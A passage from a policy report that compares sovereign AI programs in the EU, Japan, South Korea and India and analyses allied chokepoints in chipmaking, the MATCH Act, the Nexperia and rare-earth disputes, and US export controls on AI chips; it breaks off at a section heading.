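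The government chose five teams for the contest, dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and then added a startup, Motif Technologies, through an extra selection round. In August it dropped Motif and kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It will narrow these to two finalists in February 2027.

Motif's elimination was odd because it had the best benchmark result. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives each team's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of model ability:

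| Team | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

The index supplied only 25 of the 100 points in the evaluation, a separate government test 15, experts 35 and users 25. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. The lead shrank because the index's 100-point scale was converted to a 25-point one. The government replied that it also cared about whether people could use the models. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) quotes a vice minister who called Motif's technology world class but rated its usability slightly lower.

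Both sides have a point, because the contest had two aims. South Korea eliminated the wrong team if it wanted the model closest to the frontier, but usability deserved a lot of weight if it wanted models that hospitals and factories would adopt. The remaining teams had also fallen far short of the original target, which was 95 percent of the score of the world's best model. Upstage's score was 79 percent of Motif's, so it was at most 79 percent of the best model's.

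The government responded by adding a second program. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a 4.7 trillion won investment (about $3.5 billion) that would begin in 2027. The state would take equity, and participating companies would have to match its money. The stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is less ambitious than matching the best American ones. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the older contest will continue and focus on models for industry and public services.

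Most of the new money would go to hardware. The science ministry's 2027 budget proposal sets aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The hardware budget comes to nearly $290,000 per chip. Japan's total public contribution to Noetra, including research, comes to about $225,000 for each chip Noetra plans to install. The Korean figure may be higher because it also covers buildings, networking and years of operation, or because the ministry may be counting a module with several processors as one chip.

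In the meantime, the government is renting computing for the contest's three remaining teams, at about 120 billion won (roughly $90 million) for six months. It describes the support as about 1,000 chips. That probably means 1,000 for each team, which works out to about $7 per chip-hour. If the teams shared 1,000 chips, the price would be about $20 per chip-hour, which is implausibly high.

Private purchases are larger than government ones. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for government projects and most of the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. These companies will use many of their chips in factories, cars and cloud services, so only some of the total will train national models.

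President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament in November to approve 21.3 trillion won for AI and three related industrial projects in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 amount (AsiaOne, *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment*, 2026). Because this was a request, it counts as announced funding.

### India: cheap computing for many projects

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (10,372 crore), worth about $1.25 billion when the government approved it in 2024. It mainly subsidizes computing. Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the price for researchers and startups that use them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 companies that have won bids, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. The government said in 2025 that it had added about 38,000 chips to the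 program.

Subsidized use appears to be much smaller. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects. That equals about 1,060 chips running nonstop for a year, or all 38,000 running for ten days. The government may count its support for the largest models separately, in which case the total is higher. Still, it makes sense that the suppliers also want foreign customers, because a provider loses money while its chips sit idle, and exports could keep the capacity in India until local demand grows.

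India's government has chosen to support 20 model proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) says that the minister in charge highlighted three developers to parliament. Sarvam AI has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.AI has built a speech-to-speech model, and BharatGen has built models for several languages. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its quality, as OLMo's results against the far larger Grok 4 showed.

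Sarvam, India's main model developer, is the closest the country has to a national champion. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may receive 1 to 2 percent of the company in return for subsidized computing. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Nvidia has also bought a stake, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. Nvidia is the company India might most need to replace after a cutoff.

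In November 2026 Sarvam drew criticism when it said it would also offer customers open-weight models from other developers, including Chinese ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support has to answer for what it was supposed to build, but they put more of the blame on India's policy, which they say picks champions without creating an industry around them. Sarvam's decision makes commercial sense, because a company that serves only its own model will lose business if another developer's free model gives better answers.

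The largest Indian data-center projects are private, and the three gigawatt-scale ones would together match the full Abu Dhabi campus. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025. The hub would greatly increase the compute in India, but an American company would own it, so India would be no safer from a cutoff there than Europe is with its American cloud providers.

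### The four programs compared

| | European Union | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | Up to seven gigafactories | Noetra | Model contest; frontier program from 2027 | IndiaAI Mission |
| Public money announced | Just over €10bn ($11.4bn) | Up to ¥1tn ($6.2bn) | 4.7tn won ($3.5bn) for the frontier program | ₹103.7bn ($1.25bn) |
| Committed or being spent | About €1bn | ¥387.3bn ($2.4bn) for fiscal 2026 | About 120bn won ($90m) for the contest's current stage | 9.3 million chip-hours approved |
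| Chips available | About 24,000 in JUPITER | Existing machines of Japanese providers | About 3,000, rented for the contest | About 38,000 signed up |
| Chips planned | About 1.8 million H100-equivalents if the full €30bn arrives | 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | 10,000 Vera Rubin class | A 1.1-exaflop AI computer |
| Leading domestic model | Magistral Medium: 75.3% on MMLU-Pro (2025) | Noetra's first model still in development | Motif 3: 47 on the Artificial Analysis index; best remaining team 37 | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model |

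The model scores come from different tests and years, so they can't be used to rank the four places. The two rows on money are more informative. Japan has assigned more than a third of its public total, while the EU has committed about a tenth. Even these sums are closer to promises than to records of spending, because a government can assign money to one year and spend it later. India's program is the smallest but offered the most chips, because it pays for the use of machines that private companies buy.

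### What each program is for

A government might want its own AI to compete at the frontier, to protect itself if foreign suppliers cut off access, or to strengthen domestic industry. Each aim calls for different spending, and a program can do well at one and fail at another.

The EU and South Korea describe the EU's plan and South Korea's new program in terms of frontier competition, but both are far too small to compete at the frontier. South Korea's 10,000 units would provide about 1 percent of the computing power a leading company might use at the end of 2027, even if each unit were worth 20 H100s. The EU's seven gigafactories would provide about 10 percent, but it would be split among separate sites whose operators have their own customers. Neither program could produce a frontier model without a large gain in efficiency. If allies pooled their funds to build a model together, they would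 narrow the gap but not close it.

A country needs less to insure itself against a cutoff of foreign AI. To keep its hospitals, ministries and power companies working, it needs installed chips, a local operator, a copy of a decent model and engineers who can maintain it. South Korea comes closest to this kind of insurance. Its contest increasingly favors models that Korean teams developed independently, and fear of losing access to foreign models is an explicit motive. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links the program to defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

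South Korea's planned AI service for the general public shows how cheaply a country can insure against losing basic AI services. Three groups of companies will offer every resident a chatbot and AI agents based on domestic models. The 2027 budget proposal includes 250 billion won (about $190 million) for the service, enough to rent roughly 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The science ministry expects these to serve 10 million people a day, about a fifth of the population. At that rate, 10,000 chips could serve the whole country. A country can therefore keep ordinary services going with less than a gigawatt of computing capacity, though agents that write software or run for hours would need many more chips.

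The European plan also provides some insurance if European companies operate the sites and reserve capacity for emergencies. India's subsidies provide less insurance. Amazon and Google have mostly rented out the chips they design instead of selling them, so part of India's supply may depend on foreign operators who could withdraw.

Japan's program makes the most sense as industrial policy. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040. It also hopes to win more than 30 percent of a world robot market that it expects to reach 60 trillion yen. Meeting a third of that target would bring in 6 trillion yen in sales, six times what the state is putting into Noetra. Japan has strong robot makers, including Fanuc and Yaskawa, that have invested in the project. American developers can't simply collect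 these companies' factory data from the internet.

The risk is that American or Chinese robot models will improve faster and Japanese manufacturers will buy those instead. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, has called the project a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2030 target for a model that understands the physical world does leave rivals plenty of time.

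India's program is also mainly industrial, with an emphasis on language. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, describes Sarvam's strategy as making localization and deployment part of the product. This strategy can succeed even if Sarvam's models never approach the frontier, because a farmer who speaks only Odia gains little from a model's strength in English. However, frontier models are also getting better at Indian languages, which threatens Sarvam's advantage.

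### Whether the money is wasted

Critics argue that governments can't keep up, because by the time a public program has set a target, held a competition, signed contracts and built, the target is out of date. Noetra's cluster will start up 23 months after the company's launch. If the world's stock of compute triples every year, it will have grown about eightfold in that time, and the cluster's share of it will be about an eighth of what it would have been in July 2026. South Korea's 95 percent target lasted little more than a year, which supports the critics more directly. Bae himself has asked whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier is still valid when AI trends change "every three to six months."

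*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports related criticisms from two Korean professors. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to choose the new frontier model, if it succeeds, over the winner of the older contest. The state would then have paid twice for models that do the same job. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns that next year's frontier will differ from today's, and wants the government to first specify the new model's purpose and timeline.

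Defenders can reply that a domestic model is insurance against losing access to foreign ones, so it does not have to match the best systems to be worth having. After a cutoff, the only alternative to it may be no model at all, and a domestic model that is 6 to 12 months behind could still do nearly everything that the best systems did a year earlier. A domestic model is also useful without a cutoff, because a buyer with an alternative can refuse a price increase or an unwelcome condition.

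The critics' best answer is that a country can get the same insurance by downloading an open-weight model, which costs almost nothing and may well be better than the domestic one. This is a serious objection to training models from scratch, but not to buying chips, since a downloaded model needs machines to run on. A country also needs people who understand how to train and repair models, and they are hard to keep without models to build. The Korean government worries about losing the skills its teams gained in the contest's first year. Some agencies will also refuse to trust a foreign model with defense or police work, even when they can inspect its parameters.

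These points favor buying chips and paying engineers over trying to win a benchmark, and small programs over large ones. The first 10,000 chips give a country that had none a good deal of protection, but the next 100,000 mostly help it compete, which none of the four can do at their current budgets.

The value of a domestic model as insurance also depends on the kind of cutoff. If an American company stops serving a country, a domestic model can take over much of the work. But a lagging domestic model adds very little if the company keeps selling its older models and saves its best one for its own research, as OpenBrain does, because the country already has access to something at least as good. Lagging is also a problem in cyber defense, where a year-old model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model can find.

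A six-month lag also matters more when progress speeds up, because a domestic model six months behind the leading models would then be much further behind in ability. Sovereign AI programs are therefore worth most if AI improves steadily for another decade, and least in an intelligence explosion.

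## Allied control of chipmaking equipment and memory

Europe, Japan and South Korea plan to buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, but Nvidia's chips depend on machines, materials and memory from those same places. Several companies in allied countries occupy chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can halt production elsewhere. The Dutch and Japanese governments have already used their chokepoints, under American pressure, to slow Chinese chipmaking, but using one to win concessions from Washington would be much harder.

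### What makes a supplier hard to replace

A supplier is a strong chokepoint if its customers have no substitute, if a substitute would take years to build, and if customers keep needing its parts, service or supplies. Without that continuing need, an equipment maker could stop a factory from expanding by refusing to sell it more machines, but the factory could keep running the machines it already owns.

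The MATCH Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment, uses a narrower test. The committee text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), covers equipment that no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others) makes both in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The high-volume condition is sensible, since a laboratory prototype can't supply a factory. The text's examples include electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place, and radio-frequency power generators, so the maker of an obscure component can be as hard to replace as ASML.

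Every key maker of chips below 10 nanometers relies on ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. Nanometer labels name chip generations, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce its light. ASML shipped its first pre-production machines in 2010, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume until about 2019. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes engineers from ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron working full time inside customers' plants, where they calibrate machines and swap parts.

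Glass absorbs EUV light, so ASML's machines steer it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Zeiss is as hard to replace as ASML, but ASML is its only customer for these mirrors and owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss unit that makes them. Germany would also struggle to use this chokepoint on its own, because goods of this kind move freely within the European Union, leaving Berlin no ordinary export license to refuse.

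Japan's strength is spread over many companies. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, for EUV printing and then develop the pattern. Lasertec makes the machines that use EUV light to inspect EUV masks, the templates for each chip layer. A few Japanese chemical companies make most of the photoresist. Factories use it up continuously, so a cutoff would affect production within weeks.

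Cutting off materials can fail, however. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, Japan tightened exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean companies used their stockpiles, bought photoresist from a plant in Belgium and developed domestic suppliers, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

High-bandwidth memory is a Korean chokepoint only because the American supplier Micron could not quickly replace SK Hynix and Samsung. A new memory plant takes years to build, and chip designers must test each supplier's memory before using it. By withholding memory, South Korea could stop new AI chips from being finished, but it could not shut down chips already in use, because installed memory works without further support from its maker.

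| Supplier | Substitute today | Time to build one | Continuing need |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, EUV machines | None | Probably a decade from scratch | Parts, calibration, software |
| Zeiss, EUV mirrors | None | Similar to ASML's | Repairs and replacements |
| Tokyo Electron, EUV coating | Very little | Several years | Parts and service |
| Lasertec, EUV mask inspection | Very little | Several years | Parts and service |
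| Japanese photoresist makers | Some, in smaller amounts | Months to years | Constant, as factories use it up |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, memory | Micron, which is smaller | Years for new plants | None after installation |

### How the controls work in law

ASML's machines are subject to Dutch export licensing because they ship from the Netherlands. The Dutch government can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. Japan has a similar system, and since July 2023 it has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for about 40 friendly countries and territories.

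The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made products. A foreign machine falls under American rules if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for China. For some lithography machines Washington has set the threshold at zero, so a single American component is enough. A separate rule, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made with American technology or in a factory that uses American equipment, even if they contain no American parts. A company that disobeys risks fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology, and almost no toolmaker could survive without that technology.

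The United States has sometimes let an ally's export license replace its own. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced a license requirement for two of ASML's older machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which had previously needed an American license. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that, under the American regulation, the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead. The change probably did not affect which machines could reach China. An ally can keep formal control in this way as long as its decisions match those of the United States.

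### From the 2019 license to the 2026 bill

The Dutch government has withheld a license for sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there. Chinese companies could still buy its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on its own equipment makers and then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Japan's license requirements took effect in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began requiring licenses for ASML's 2000i and later immersion machines. In October a new American rule restricted sales of some less advanced immersion machines to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. At the end of the year the Dutch government partly revoked a license it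 had granted for two newer models. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) said this affected a small number of Chinese customers and would not materially change the company's 2023 results.

China's commerce ministry blamed the September 2024 license requirement for the two older models on the United States, which it accused of coercing other countries into tightening controls (van Gerven, 2024, *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*). Washington last made a substantial update to its own rules in December 2024, when it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, including Korean memory made with American technology. The Trump administration has not changed the equipment rules, and Congress has tried to take over setting them.

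### The MATCH Act

The bill, introduced on April 2, 2026, would require the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to match American controls or have Washington apply those controls to their companies. In the House committee's version it would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies would list chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. American diplomats would ask allies to presume denial for sales of that equipment anywhere in China and for sales of nearly anything to the listed factories. Servicing equipment there would also need a license.
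3. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that every ally had complied or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The Commerce Department would then apply American controls to equipment from the countries named, including any machine with more than zero percent controlled American content.

An ally that complied later could get the American controls lifted, but they would return within 60 days of a finding that the ally had weakened its own controls, for example by approving too many licenses. The equipment ban would exempt factories that foreign companies already own in China. This matters to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large share of their ordinary memory there.

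Lawmakers have changed the bill several times. The version introduced in April gave allies 150 days, named five Chinese companies and banned DUV sales to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. After industry objections, lawmakers dropped a nationwide ban on one type of etching machine. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls that change somewhat cosmetic because Chinese chipmakers could not legally buy the machines anyway.

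Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by December 8, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, and in July lawmakers moved it and two other chip bills into the annual defense act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval, which *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes as the last needed to attach the bills. That version gives allies 150 days. It also lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines with an American license, while earlier drafts banned such servicing. If officials deny most license applications, this change will have little effect.

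Days later the bill was in doubt again. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called it too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027. The Dutch had been lobbying hard against it. Their foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners." The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the parliament had written to Congress and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had sought European support. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week. A delay would coincide with a middle power's objections but would not show that they caused it, since Gallego had his own reasons.

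The bill's supporters reasonably object that the present rules bar American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories but allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so. Senator Ricketts, one of the sponsors, argues that allied companies also fill orders American ones have to refuse (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). CNAS (2026) describes a coordination problem in which even allies that share the concern about China don't want to be the first to give up its market.

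Chinese customers accounted for about 30 percent of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive, and ASML expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### What the controls have done to Chinese chipmaking

China can make some advanced chips without EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes 7-nanometer-class chips with imported DUV machines and a technique called multi-patterning. The factory splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment. The technique becomes less practical with each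 chip generation. As of April 2026, CNAS found that China still could not make advanced chips at scale.

The controls therefore seem to have limited the number of chips China makes more than its ability to make them at all. That is still a serious handicap in a race measured in compute.

China bought many older machines before the rules tightened. In November 2023, two months after the Dutch controls began and while ASML could still ship under existing licenses, the value of China's lithography imports from the Netherlands was up 1,050 percent, according to Chinese customs data cited by Evertiq, an electronics trade site. China then spent a record $26 billion on chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of 2024, as Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024) reports. Some of this equipment was for ordinary, unrestricted chips. Still, every announced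 deadline gives buyers time to stockpile, and so would the MATCH Act's 150 or 240 days. The House text requires officials to report steps against stockpiling before they extend the deadline.

The fight over servicing is mainly about machines that China already owns. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all of these machines would be inoperable within a year without servicing from ASML and Tokyo Electron. It doubts this, because most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese and could change employers. Parts are a bigger problem, because a DUV machine's laser wears out and the usual replacements come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply some, but nobody seems to know how well they would work in ASML's machines.

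ChinaTalk judges that Chinese-made etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but that Chinese-made lithography machines are not. Chiu writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (2026) that China's new immersion lithography machines are not ready for production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had an EUV prototype that produced the right light but had not printed working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

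Supporters and opponents of tighter controls each say the other side's policy speeds up Chinese toolmakers. Chiu argues that continued foreign servicing helps them progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says limiting sales pushes Chinese toolmakers to build their own machines faster. Both effects are plausible, but the one Dassen describes is probably weaker than it was in 2019. OSW estimates that China spent around $150 billion on its chip industry between 2014 and 2020, and an offer from ASML to sell it more DUV machines is unlikely to make it stop now.

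### What 700 EUV machines could print

The Europe 2031 scenario estimates that ASML's EUV machines could, in theory, print enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 on. The estimate draws on work by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031.

The total depends on how many machines are working each year. If about 300 were in use at the start of 2026, close to the number ASML had shipped, and the fleet grows steadily to 700 by the end of 2031, the average over those six years is 500 machines, or 3,000 machine-years of work. Dividing 780 and 870 gigawatts by 3,000 gives 0.26 to 0.29 gigawatts per machine per year, so it takes between three and four machines, working for a year, to print the chips for one gigawatt.

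A standard EUV machine costs roughly $200 million. At Stargate UAE's cost of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, the chips that one machine prints each year go into $10 billion to $11 billion worth of data centers.

Phones, laptops and ordinary memory also need EUV. If AI gets half of the EUV capacity, the machines could support 390 to 430 gigawatts. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts in 2031, just below that range, and also predicts that memory and packaging will limit production.

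Under the same assumptions, if ASML stopped delivering EUV machines in January 2027 but kept servicing the ones it had already sold, the fleet would stay at about 367 machines instead of growing by 67 a year.

| Deliveries | Machines in use, 2027 average | Machines in use, 2031 average | Loss of output in 2027 | Loss of output in 2031 | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 400 | 667 | – | – | – |
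| Stop for 2027 only | 367 | 600 | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Stop for five years | 367 | 367 | 8% | 45% | 31% |

A one-year interruption would be hard to notice at first. The real loss in 2027 would probably be below 8 percent, because a new machine takes months to install and a chip takes months to pass through the factory. After five years, chipmakers would have little more than half the capacity they had planned.

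AI companies might not bear most of that loss. About 333 machines would supply half of the planned 2031 capacity, and the frozen fleet would still have 367. If AI companies outbid nearly everyone else, they could get almost as many chips as before, while buyers of phones and laptops would face shortages. This shift would take time because factories set up their production lines for particular products.

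Withdrawing service would work much faster. If all EUV machines failed at a steady rate over twelve months, output would fall by half in the first year instead of by 8 percent. This estimate applies the pessimistic view of DUV machines in China to EUV, so it is close to a worst case.

Withholding memory would also take effect faster than withholding new chipmaking machines. If SK Hynix and Samsung, assumed here to make four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, stopped selling it for a year, AI chip production would fall by about four-fifths once stocks ran out. If the world's AI compute would otherwise have grown to between 2.25 and 3 times its size in that year, it would end up 44 to 53 percent below that level.

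Any of these interruptions would mainly hurt the American side. China has no EUV machines and can't legally buy Korean high-bandwidth memory, so it would lose little and the American lead would shrink. How quickly an interruption takes effect matters just as much. The decisive events in *AI 2027* happen within a single year, and a halt to new EUV machines would have almost no effect in that time. Only a withdrawal of service or memory could change that scenario's outcome. If AGI arrives in the 2030s instead, control over new machines could have a large effect.

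### Why a chokepoint may not give leverage

A supplier that controls a chokepoint can do damage, but its government has leverage only if threatening that damage can change another government's behavior. The supplier's government must be able to carry out the threat on its own authority and be willing to bear the consequences. The other government must see giving in as less harmful than waiting or retaliating. Proposals to trade equipment for access to AI models depend on all three conditions.

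ASML's machines contain American parts, so the Netherlands doesn't fully control their supply. Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and Washington could block its export to the Netherlands. That would also hurt the United States, because the factories that make American AI chips would stop receiving new machines. But ASML would lose revenue at once, while chip output would barely drop in the first year. Washington could therefore hold out longer than The Hague in a dispute that lasted months, but probably not in one that lasted five years.

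A Dutch ban on EUV exports, meant to put pressure on the United States, would first hurt two other middle powers, Taiwan and South Korea. Most EUV machines go to TSMC in Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. American AI companies would feel the effects later, as customers of those chipmakers.

Dependence on American protection is a greater obstacle for Japan and South Korea, which host American troops and face China and North Korea. A halt to memory exports would be the fastest of these threats to take effect but perhaps the least believable, because Seoul would risk its main military alliance. The Dutch rely on the United States through NATO, while European governments are worried about Russia. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act won't break these alliances, since they have survived American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO.

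Allies have resisted American rules of this kind before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk points out that those governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the revenue of particular companies. The case still suggests that allies can refuse an American demand more easily than they can impose one, because refusing only requires them to keep selling.

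### Nexperia and rare earths

Two disputes in 2025 tested how well governments can turn control over a supply into leverage. One involved Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech that makes simple chips for cars, many of which cost only a few cents. On September 30 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that let him block decisions at Nexperia, because he feared Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

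On October 4 Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's plants in China, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers in several countries warned of shutdowns within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers need months to test a replacement, and few had large stocks. China began allowing exports again after Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19.

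The Netherlands had legal authority over the headquarters, but China controlled an essential step in producing the chips. The Dutch government also seems to have underestimated how quickly Beijing would respond. The White House announced the resumption of exports as part of its own deal with China, so a dispute that began in the Netherlands ended in talks between the two superpowers, which is good evidence for the two-player view. The dispute doesn't show that ASML's position is equally weak, since no Chinese plant performs an essential step in building an EUV machine.

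China's rare-earth controls are the clearest recent example of a country gaining leverage from a chokepoint. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Several car plants abroad had to pause production. In the talks that followed, Washington lowered tariffs and lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed during the dispute.

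In October Beijing announced much wider rules. Imitating the American rules on content, they covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. After the October 30 meeting, Beijing suspended the rules for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to many Chinese subsidiaries.

China could do this because it made the decision alone, does not rely on the United States for its defense and lost little revenue. Factories use magnets every day, so the shortage took effect within weeks. The Dutch have none of these advantages when they withhold new EUV machines from an ally. But their leverage lasts longer than China's, because other countries can open rare-earth refineries within a few years, sooner than anyone is likely to match ASML in volume.

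Allies' dependence on Chinese rare earths also limits the pressure they can put on China. ASML's machines and many of its suppliers' products contain rare-earth magnets. If the Netherlands stops ASML from servicing older machines in China, Beijing could respond by delaying magnet exports, which could slow the production of new EUV machines for Taiwan and South Korea.

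## Whether allies and partners belong to the American side

Dutch machines, Korean memory and Emirati electricity all add to American AI capacity, so forecasters often count them as American. Leopold Aschenbrenner does this openly by proposing an alliance. *AI 2027* seems to do it by counting compute by user, which would put Stargate UAE in the American total. Counting this way assumes that these countries can't switch to Chinese suppliers, that Washington will keep supplying them, and that their governments want the same outcome from the race as Washington. In late 2026 these countries couldn't replace American chips at scale, but they could replace many American models, and Washington had already cut off foreign access to a frontier model once.

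### How Washington has sorted countries

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put every country in one of three tiers. In the top tier, 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips with few limits. In the bottom tier, China, Russia and some 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India were in the middle tier, as were more than half of the EU's members.

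Each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Approved companies could import more. American cloud companies, for instance, could build data centers there if they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. The basic limit would have covered about a fifth of the computing capacity planned for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

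The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. Formally, it adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On May 15, the two presidents unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates went from a rationed customer to a favored one at least as much because of the change in US policy as because of their own promises.

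A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-center equipment, models, security and applications, and the government supports those it approves with loans and diplomacy. The Diffusion Rule rationed chips to keep control of them, while the exports program aims to make other countries dependent on American products before Chinese companies can do the same with theirs. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares this kind of strategy to the oil trade, in which a dominant supplier gains influence by adjusting the flow and rarely cuts anyone off.

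The United States still rations AI chip sales abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries.

Two bills would write parts of this sorting into law. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. It would also let trusted American companies ship to friendly countries without a license, which would protect partners from a sudden change of policy. The Chip Security Act's location checks would also cover chips in partners' data centers. Neither bill was law in early December 2026, but lawmakers were trying to pass both, along with the MATCH Act, through the annual defense act.

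### Pax Silica

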